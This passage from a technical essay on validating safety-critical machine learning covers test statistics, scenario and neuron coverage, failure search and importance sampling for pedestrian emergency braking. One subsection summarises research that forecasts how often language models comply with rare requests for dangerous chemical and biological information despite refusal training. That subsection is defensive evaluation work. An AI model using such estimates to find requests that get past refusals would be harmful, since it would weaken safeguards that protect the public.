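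A single failure can also eliminate the saving. The worst prior then puts the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which the failure has refuted, so the method gives no support to the claim. Engineers can prevent this by also stating the lowest rate the system could have. If they choose 1 in a million, a test with one failure needs about 54,000 encounters, which is more than the 47,400 required without any prior.

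### Cells around known images

Dong and colleagues propose to supply the missing knowledge by examining how the network behaves close to images it has already seen. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability that an input in use will fall in each one. Together, these probabilities make up the operational profile. They also try many slight variations to estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the network misclassifies. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, just as weighting each condition by its frequency gives an overall miss rate.

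The method gets many test cases from each labelled image. It relies on the observation that, in common image collections, two images with different correct labels always differ by at least a certain amount. Every image in a small enough cell should therefore have the same correct label, so nobody has to label the variations by hand.

But most cells contain no labelled image. For these, Dong and colleagues assume that the network's majority answer is usually right and use it as the correct label. If a cell contained images of the woman under her umbrella and the network found no pedestrian in any of them, the method would label the cell "no pedestrian" and record a perfect score.

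Dong and colleagues tried their method on three artificial collections of points in a square. The networks misclassified 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.8% of the test points, while the method estimated misclassification probabilities of 0.5%, 0.8% and 0.5%. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to robustness, meaning that slight variations rarely change the networks' answers. But if the test points represent operation, the error rate on them is already a fair estimate of the same probability, and two of the three estimates are far too low. The published upper limits, at 97.5% confidence, are almost identical to the estimates, but the paper's formula and variances give limits 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher, so one of the published columns probably contains an error. Even these higher limits are well below two of the three test error rates.

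Real images have so many possible cells that the method can examine only a sample, taken around images that developers have collected. It also estimates the operational profile from a compressed version of those images, which is accurate only if the collection resembles actual use. Dong and colleagues note that training data often differ from actual use because developers deliberately balance the categories. They list these assumptions and describe learning the profile from sparse data as an unsolved problem.

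### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers a limit on a network's true error that developers can calculate from the training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such generalisation-error bounds in hazard analysis. A typical bound has this form, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

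true error ≤ training error + a penalty for complexity

The penalty is necessary because training selects one network from many candidates, and some candidates will fit the training data by luck. In the simplest version, the developers choose among N candidates and the winner makes no errors on n training examples. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error is at most (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n. If N is 1, there was no selection, and at 95% confidence the formula reduces to the rule of three.

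A network with a million parameters of 8 bits each is one of 2^8,000,000 candidates, so ln N is about 5.5 million. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 55 billion training images without an error, whereas about 30,000 held-out images would be enough. More refined bounds use a smaller penalty, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that those available in 2020 still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude. They thought the bounds were more immediately useful for choosing between networks, because networks with lower bounds tended to have lower errors.

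Kaindl and Kramer plan to calculate the bound, use it to estimate how often the hazard occurs, and add training data until the estimate is low enough. The bound assumes that training images and future images come from the same distribution, which nobody can verify from the training set alone. They particularly want to add unusual and difficult cases, but warn that doing so may break this assumption.

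## What scenario coverage shows

The zero-failure bound depends only on the number of tests. Thirty thousand failure-free encounters with pedestrians could all take place on one street on one sunny afternoon, so developers have to show separately that the tests resemble driving on the road. Scenario coverage, the share of a predefined set of situations that the tests have exercised, helps with part of that.

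### From an ODD to a list

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range of values. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value, so engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian crosses in front of the car at night |
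| Logical | Car at 10 to 60 km/h, pedestrian at 0.5 to 3 m/s, 10 to 80 m apart, street lighting of 0 to 20 lux |
| Concrete | Car at 42 km/h, pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, 31 m apart, 5 lux |

A coverage figure means little unless readers know which level of scenario it refers to. Running the concrete scenario in the table once covers the functional scenario completely. If developers divide each of the four ranges into ten steps, the same run covers 1 of 10,000 combinations, or 0.01%.

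Engineers often list the conditions in an ODD using the six layers of PEGASUS, a German research project: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that such a list specifies where a system may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They add a list of 21 driving behaviours: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for "hubs", the depots where trucks load and unload.

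Combining one behaviour with a setting for every layer gives a scenario family, which has its own entry conditions and pass criteria. In the worked example, a truck changes lanes on a three-lane highway at night, on a wet road. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane, leaving 1.5 seconds to a collision. To pass, the truck must keep a minimum time to collision, which the example raises by an illustrative 20% for rain and darkness. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle near the centre of the new lane within three seconds.

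If each layer had only four settings, the 21 behaviours would produce 21 × 4⁶ = 86,016 families, although many would make no sense, such as docking on a highway.

Pedestrian AEB fits badly into this list. The table includes emergency braking only among the highway behaviours. It lists avoiding pedestrians at crossings among the city behaviours, but classifies it mainly as steering. A developer who followed the table literally would have no entry for emergency braking on a city street. Shinde and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and incomplete, but the gap shows how easily a careful list can leave out an ordinary hazard.

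Developers can also build the scenario list from recorded driving. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with having experts write the list. Experts can check their list for completeness against a formal description of the domain, but some of their scenarios may not correspond to real traffic. Scenarios extracted automatically from recordings are realistic, but the list can contain only what somebody recorded.

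### Covering combinations

Ten factors with four values each, such as four light levels and four kinds of clothing, produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Amersbach and Winner (2019) accept in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* that nobody can test every combination. They converted the distance that a statistical road test would require into a number of scenarios, and found that it was still about ten times the number developers could simulate.

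Combinatorial testing has the more modest goal of covering every pair or triple of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are only 720 pairs of values to cover. They also form 120 triples, each with 64 combinations, which makes 7,680 triples of values. A single test covers 45 pairs of values and 120 triples, so covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 tests and in practice perhaps 30.

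Pairwise testing reduces a million tests to thirty here, but it will find every failure only if each failure is caused by a single value or pair of values, whatever the other factors are. The failure must also happen every time that value or pair occurs.

This is often plausible for conventional software, where a programmer may have mishandled a particular pair of settings. It is less plausible for a trained network, which might fail to detect a woman only when it is dark, the road is wet and she is carrying an umbrella. Thirty tests cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680 triples of settings, so a set that covers every pair could easily leave out that triple. Even if the set includes it, a network that fails to detect her in one of five such encounters will probably pass.

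Testing all the triples would take at least 64 tests, which is still practical in a simulator. But no number of tests on these ten factors will reveal a failure that depends on an eleventh.

### Situations nobody has listed

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into those that lead to hazardous behaviour and those that do not. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standard as original because it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low.

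Covering a list of scenarios provides evidence only about those scenarios. To gauge how much the list leaves out, developers can check how often new types of scenario still turn up in recorded driving.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a version of the coupon collector's problem. A collector of football stickers wants to know how many to buy before owning every player. Here each recorded traffic situation is a sticker, and each scenario type, such as a lane change, is a player. The method has four steps:

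1. Sort the recordings into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a probability, and scale down the others to make room.
3. Simulate drawing situations at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in, say, 95% of the simulations.

If developers have more recordings than this and have seen no new type, they conclude that they are not missing any type as common as the imaginary one.

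With 15 known types and an imaginary one that occurs once in 1,000 situations, the coupon-collector argument gave a requirement of 2,991 recordings. The zero-failure bound for a rate of 1 in 1,000 is 2,995. The two numbers are close because the rarest type usually appears last, so the time needed to find every type is mostly the time needed to find that one. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, the coupon-collector argument therefore reduces to the zero-failure bound, applied to a new type appearing instead of the car failing to brake.

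In another example, Hauer and colleagues assume 50,000 recordings of 45 types. That is enough to rule out, at 99% confidence, a missing type that occurs with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which they calculate takes 46,561 recordings. The 99% is the chance that the recordings would have included such a type if it existed, not, as they say, the probability that no such type exists. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a type ten times rarer would take about 460,000 recordings. They report 512,982, probably a small error, because their simulations with two other sets of types came close to 460,000.

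In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second extracts from the recordings into categories.

| Categories | Recordings needed, imaginary type 1 in 1,000 | Recordings needed, imaginary type 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
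| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues say the first column of results contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types made no difference. The two findings are probably compatible. If the rarest of the 128 types contained one of the 9,841 training recordings, the zero-failure bound for finding that type again would be about 29,500, close to the published figure. The simulation would then mostly have measured how long it takes to find a rare known type. When the imaginary type was rarer than any known one, the number of types again made almost no difference.

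Two other features of the study call for caution about these figures. The team balanced the data so that lane keeping, changes to the left and changes to the right were about equally common, although they are not on a motorway. The network also assigns every recording to the nearest existing category, so a truly strange situation would join a familiar category and not count as new.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs independent recordings and that the probability of the imaginary type is hard to choose. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

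### How much of the future is unseen

The coupon-collector argument limits how common any single missing type can be, but many rare types can add up. A hundred missing types that each occur once in 100,000 events would together account for 1 event in 1,000.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses this total. If n events include N₁ types that appeared exactly once, then:

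share of future events that belong to unseen types ≈ N₁ / n

If developers record 4,000 events and 12 scenario types appear only once, about 0.3% of future events (12/4,000) should be of types they have never seen.

We can see why by removing one of the 4,000 events at random. Its type is missing from the remaining 3,999 only if it was one of the 12 events whose type appeared only once, and the chance of that is 0.3%. The next event on the road has about the same chance of being a type missing from the 4,000.

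The general formula, which *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* explains for the study of language, replaces the count r of each type with an adjusted count:

r* = (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ

Here Nᵣ is the number of types that appeared r times. For an unseen type, r is 0 and the adjusted count is N₁/N₀. The number of unseen types, N₀, is unknown, but it cancels when we multiply by it to get their total count, which is N₁. The estimate therefore gives the combined frequency of the unseen types, but not how many there are or what they look like.

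By the rule of three, any particular type that did not appear in 4,000 events has a probability below about 0.075%, at 95% confidence. It would take at least four such types to make up 0.3%, so the developers are probably missing several.

The estimate is fairly rough when N₁ is small. If another five types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.53%. At 0.3%, a fleet that encounters a million events a year would meet about 3,000 events of types missing from the list. Most of those events might be harmless, since the estimate doesn't measure danger.

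Repeating the estimate as data accumulate shows whether the unseen share is falling. If 40,000 events contain 120 types seen once, the estimated unseen share is still 0.3%, even though the developers have collected ten times as much data. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns about this situation, in which a large number of rare events can each trigger a failure and finding enough of them before release may cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard.

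Both methods also depend on how developers define a type. If they classify encounters by speed and lighting, an encounter with a woman carrying an umbrella counts as another pedestrian crossing at night, and the estimated share of unseen events goes down. Roßberg and colleagues object similarly to methods that describe scenarios with predefined tags, such as the one that de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. Tags cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes. Automatic sorting has the same weakness if the recordings omit what matters. The motorway data contained only vehicle positions and speeds, so analysing them could not reveal unfamiliar weather.

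### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a list of situations by measuring coverage inside the network. A network consists of many units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced neuron coverage by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage reveals little about a network because almost every image runs the same lines. Neuron coverage varies much more. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, and Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage was a good measure of how thorough a test is.

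In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this on eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. They used adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer, and added a term that pushed the attacks to activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage.

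Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Some of this is expected, because an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to cause errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that raising neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but they do not claim that the measure is useless.

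Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier methods found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-guided methods were less effective at uncovering defects and making networks robust than methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the error.

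The analogy with code explains part of the failure. A test cannot expose a bug in a line of code it never runs. A network's answer, however, depends on the exact outputs of many neurons together, not on whether a test activates one faulty neuron. Neurons that earlier tests had already activated can therefore produce a wrong answer. An image of the woman with the umbrella, for example, might activate no new neurons.

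An input can also activate new neurons without causing an error. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of neuron coverage on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so coverage mostly reflected the input's novelty. Coverage tracked variety better, rising with the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations.

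NLC, a recent and more elaborate measure, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

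Kim and colleagues also partly defend coverage, arguing that it is not the same as the ability to find faults. A test set of only strange cases might reveal many faults but cover little of the network's normal behaviour. Most studies also count only adversarial examples as faults, which leaves out ordinary images that the network gets wrong.

This is a fair reply to the experiments, but it does not make neuron coverage evidence for a safety claim. A claim about pedestrians at night needs tests with pedestrians at night, and nobody knows which neurons correspond to them. Kim and colleagues describe a possible compromise called input domain coverage, in which a second network learns the main features of the inputs and developers count the combinations of features that the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. Because the second network learns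 these features from the collected data, the method is still unlikely to reveal what the data lack.

### Whether full coverage supports the claim

An argument from scenario coverage can fail at each step. The developers' list may omit a relevant situation, the car may not have passed a test in every situation listed, and the hazard may not be under control even if the list is complete and the car passed every test.

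A scenario list may omit the factor that matters. If a list combined every speed with every light level but ignored clothing, tests could cover 100% of it without including a pedestrian in reflective strips, which two of the IIHS test cars failed to detect.

A cell, meaning one combination of conditions, may also get only a single test. At 95% confidence, one pass shows only that the failure rate in that cell is below 95%. If the car passes one independent test in each of 1,000 cells, the average failure rate across the cells, weighted equally, is below about 0.3% at the same confidence level. But if the car fails half the time in one of those cells, the single test there has a 50% chance of missing the problem.

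The choice of test cases within each scenario type also matters. Hauer and colleagues recommend searching for extreme cases, because failures are more likely there than in cases drawn at random.

Finally, the pass criterion may be too weak. SMIRK passed two scenarios in which it hit the pedestrian, because the test only required it to brake. A test can also become irrelevant when the software changes. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. With more cautious software, the car might stay in its lane and keep a safe distance, but the test would no longer show whether it can change lanes safely. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) therefore argue that developers need to derive new tests for each new system and cannot simply reuse recorded drives.

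Coverage is still useful. The invented pedestrian network detected 98.7% of the people in its test, but developers couldn't tell from that score that the test contained no fog. In a coverage table, the cell for fog would be empty. Developers could see this before running any tests, and they would need no statistics to interpret it. If the safety claim includes fog, they have to either test in fog or explain why other evidence applies there.

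Shinde and colleagues found such a gap by comparing their list with published benchmarks. To their knowledge, no benchmark tests a truck's switch from normal automated driving to its fallback procedure at a loading dock, although they consider this switch one of the riskier parts of the journey. Better scores on the existing highway benchmarks would not have revealed this gap.

They also propose labelling recordings from vehicle fleets by behaviour and conditions, so that developers can see what the fleet has encountered. The count in each cell is more useful than the percentage of cells covered. Three independent encounters in fog at dusk would mark that cell as covered, but if the car brakes correctly in all three, its failure rate there could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

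## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Coverage tables show developers what they have not tested, but not where the car fails. If a car fails once in a million encounters, a few more tests in each cell will almost certainly find no failures. Developers can instead let an algorithm use the results so far to pick tests that are more likely to make the car fail.

### Finding a failure or measuring a rate

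Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish falsification, which means finding any failure, from estimating the probability of failure. Suppose an algorithm finds that a car hits a woman who runs out from behind a van in fog. That failure refutes a claim that the car always brakes, and it gives the engineers something to fix. But it does little to test a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters until someone works out how often such encounters happen.

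Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur call for different tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, shows that the quickest way to produce a failure is to run the most failure-prone situation repeatedly. That would be useless for estimating the overall failure rate, because it leaves out every other situation.

### Optimisation and adaptive stress testing

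The simplest kind of search treats failure as the low point of a score:

1. Describe a situation by numbers, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance between them and the light level.
2. Run it in a simulator and score how close the car came to failing, for instance by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.
3. Let an optimiser, a program that looks for inputs with a low score, choose the next set of numbers.
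4. Repeat until the gap reaches zero or the time runs out.

Developers can use existing optimisers to search for failures, as Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* points out. But the search needs near misses to guide it. If a car stops five metres short of every pedestrian it detects and hits the few it doesn't, the stopping distance doesn't show that an umbrella makes a pedestrian harder to detect.

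The search may also return very unlikely events, such as a pedestrian who leaps in front of the car too late for any car to stop. Developers can find more plausible failures by searching for the most likely one. Stanford AI Lab suggests subtracting λ × (probability of the situation) from the score, where λ sets the weight given to plausibility.

Adaptive stress testing applies the same idea to events that unfold over time. Moss credits Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center with developing it. It commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. For AEB it could work like this:

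1. Developers decide what the program may disturb at each time step, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or the error in her measured position, and give each disturbance a probability distribution.
2. The program picks a disturbance, and the simulator moves everything forward by one step.
3. The program receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
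4. At the end of the run it gets a bonus if the car hit the pedestrian, or a penalty that grows with the gap if the car missed her.
5. The program adjusts its choices and starts again, often for thousands of runs.

Suppose the position errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the car hits the pedestrian if one measurement is off by five standard deviations or if five in a row are each off by two. Each error lowers the log probability by half its square, so the single large error lowers it by 12.5 and the five smaller ones lower it by a total of 10. The five smaller errors are therefore about 12 times as likely (e^2.5), and the program should learn to prefer them.

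Finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate the failure rate. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all disturbance sequences that end in a collision, and any single sequence is extremely improbable. Two cars' most likely collision sequences could be equally probable, but one car could have a thousand times as many other collision sequences that are nearly as probable, and so a much higher failure rate.

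### Importance sampling

Developers who record extra drives in fog can correct the average afterwards by weighting. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual situations, so that a rare failure rate takes fewer runs to estimate. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary driving, and f(x) the chance that the car fails in it. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

If the tests draw situations from an altered distribution Q instead, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

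p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

So developers draw situations from Q, count each failure with a weight of P(x)/Q(x), and divide the total by the number of runs.

The invented pedestrian test illustrates the correction. In that test, 2% of encounters were in the dark, and the miss rate was 40% in the dark and 0.5% in good light. Suppose developers run 2,000 tests, half of them in the dark. They should see about 400 misses in the dark, each weighted by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and 5 in good light, each weighted by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimated miss rate is (400 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/2,000 = 1.29%, the same as before.

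The number of runs saved is very large when failures are rare. With n ordinary runs and a failure probability of p, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − p)/(pn)). If p is 1 in a million, reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

Suppose an ideal altered distribution makes failures occur in 10% of runs while keeping the true proportions of the different kinds of failure. Every failure then has the same weight, 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so the only uncertainty is in the share of runs that fail. The relative error of that share is √(0.9/(0.1n)), which falls to 10% after 900 runs.

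Nobody can construct this ideal distribution without already knowing all the failures and their proportions. A rough version can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed, and searching for failures can help build one. According to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, approximate knowledge of the most likely failures may be enough to choose the altered distribution, because random sampling also picks up the failures nearby. In a NASA poster, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino train a program to cause failures and then turn what it has learned into a sampling distribution.

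### When the altered distribution misses a type of failure

Suppose half of those one-in-a-million failures involve umbrellas and half involve people crouching. The developers know only about the umbrellas. Under their altered distribution, umbrella failures occur in 10% of runs, but crouching failures occur once in 10 million runs, a fifth as often as on the road.

After 900 runs, the testers will have seen about 90 umbrella failures and, almost certainly, no crouching ones. They will report a failure rate of 1 in 2 million, with a relative error of 10%, when the true rate is 1 in 1 million. They could not tell from the results that their estimate is wrong, because they calculate the error from the failures they have seen.

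The test has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding a crouching failure. That failure would have a weight of 5, so it would raise the estimate to about 1 in 180, more than 5,000 times the true rate. These rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the method is unbiased, but developers who run the test once will usually get an underestimate. If the altered distribution never produced crouching people, even the average over many runs would be wrong. Reijsbergen warns in a thesis that an unsuitable distribution can do as much harm as a suitable one does good, and can even make the variance infinite.

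*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, recommends a defensive mixture as a precaution, in which some of the runs still come from the ordinary distribution. If half the runs are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above 2, so a single unexpected failure distorts the estimate less. Even then, the 900 runs would have only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of including a crouching failure.

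### Learning from weaker versions

A good system rarely fails, so an algorithm that has to learn where the system fails has very few examples. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by training a second network on records from earlier versions of the same system, which fail more often. The second network predicts the chance of failure from the starting situation.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, a program drives a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the other, a program keeps a humanoid body standing. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, after fewer than 300,000 training runs.

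To search for failures, the researchers drew many starting situations at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, drawing each situation in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its predicted risk. Using the square root minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are right. The search figures in the table are medians over five versions of each system.

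| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictions | 5 | 33 |
| Rate to within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rate to within a factor of 3, with predictions | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictions made finding failures about 200 times faster for driving and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but they made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times faster. A search can concentrate on the worst situations, while estimating the rate requires sampling all the kinds of failure that contribute to it.

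Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary testing, 36 of them had never failed, so the tests could not rank them. The researchers used the predictions to pick a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would otherwise have chosen.

The method assumes that the final version fails in ways related to the earlier ones. This seems plausible for a network that gradually gets better at detecting people in dark clothes, but the assumption is less safe if late training fixes one weakness and introduces another. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure in some situations. They suggest also running ordinary tests, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

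They also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures during training. For a typical humanoid, this found a failure about ten times faster than random testing. But one of the five versions didn't fail in any of the old situations, though it still failed in others. Developers who retest only past failures could easily conclude, wrongly, that such a version no longer fails.

### Accelerated driving tests

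The driving task above had no traffic, but in Feng, Sun and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), the dangerous situations come from other road users. The University of Michigan team built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving. Most simulated vehicles behave naturally throughout, but at critical moments one may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. The researchers then weight each crash by how likely those moves would have been in natural traffic.

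Training that network is difficult because hardly any moments of driving matter for safety. The team therefore removed the uncritical time steps, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and joined the remaining ones together. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Test | Natural traffic | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
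| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the two-lane highway, the team checked the result against 234 million ordinary simulated drives. The car crashed in 0.3% of accelerated tests and 0.000016% of ordinary ones, but after weighting, the rates agreed within the precision of the test, including for separate types of crash. An alternative way of training the network failed this check because its weighted estimate was too low, despite the apparent progress of producing more and more crashes as training went on.

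No such check was practical for the real car, a Lincoln that drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles. Reaching that precision in 117 tests requires at least about 24 crashes. Even with an ideal altered distribution, a sample of 24 crashes would have a nearly 30% chance of missing a type that accounts for 5% of all crashes.

Importance sampling does not guarantee large speed-ups. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, on a simulated highway. Their importance sampling was only 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation. Long drives are hard because each step offers new choices and the weights multiply from step to step. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and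 Kochenderfer (2024) argue that existing methods do not scale to such tasks and propose an altered distribution that adapts as the simulated situation changes. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that covers search, estimation and related methods, is due out in November 2026.

### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, but a model that refuses a thousand test requests may still comply with one of the millions it gets after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk by extrapolating from the test requests that came closest to succeeding, rather than by searching for one that succeeds.

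A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can get different answers. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times or, for a specific output text, calculate it from the model's word probabilities. Even if the model refuses every time, the elicitation probability distinguishes requests that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour from those that had a 1 in a billion chance.

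The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test requests.

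| Request | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100, measured | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000, measured | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000, forecast | 1 in 464 |
| Top 1 in 100,000, forecast | 1 in 60 |

Written as powers of ten, the exponents are −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78, so each is two thirds of the one before.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the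 other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which would give a developer false reassurance. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was too low in 72%. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

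The total risk can be high even if the worst request rarely succeeds. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 requests.

These experiments reach only about three powers of ten beyond the test data, while deployed models handle billions of requests. The later requests also came from the same source as the test requests, but real attackers adapt, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and a new style of attack could follow a different line. The ten highest scores cannot reveal a type of request that the sample doesn't contain, just as the umbrella failures could not reveal the crouching ones.

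### What a search without failures supports

If a search finds no failures, the number of runs does not directly bound the failure rate, because the zero-failure bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of encounters and a search selects them. Jones and colleagues note that optimisers can fail by finding cases too rare ever to come up in use, or by missing real failures because they search in the wrong place or get stuck.

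Developers can bound the failure rate if they draw tests from a known altered distribution. If every kind of failure is at least k times as likely in these tests as on the road, then n independent runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the rate on the road is below about 3/(kn). With k = 100,000, as in the ideal example, 300 runs without a failure would put the rate below about 1 in 10 million. But the developers would have to justify that k even for failures nobody has found. The defensive mixture with half its runs ordinary guarantees only k = ½, so developers relying on that guarantee alone would need twice as many runs as in ordinary testing for the same bound.

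Developers can also test the search itself. They could deliberately leave umbrellas out of one network's training data and check whether the search finds the resulting defect. If it finds 20 out of 20 independently chosen defects of this sort, they can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such defects. A later search that finds no failures is then much stronger evidence of safety, though only with respect to defects like the planted ones.

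### From simulated failures to real ones

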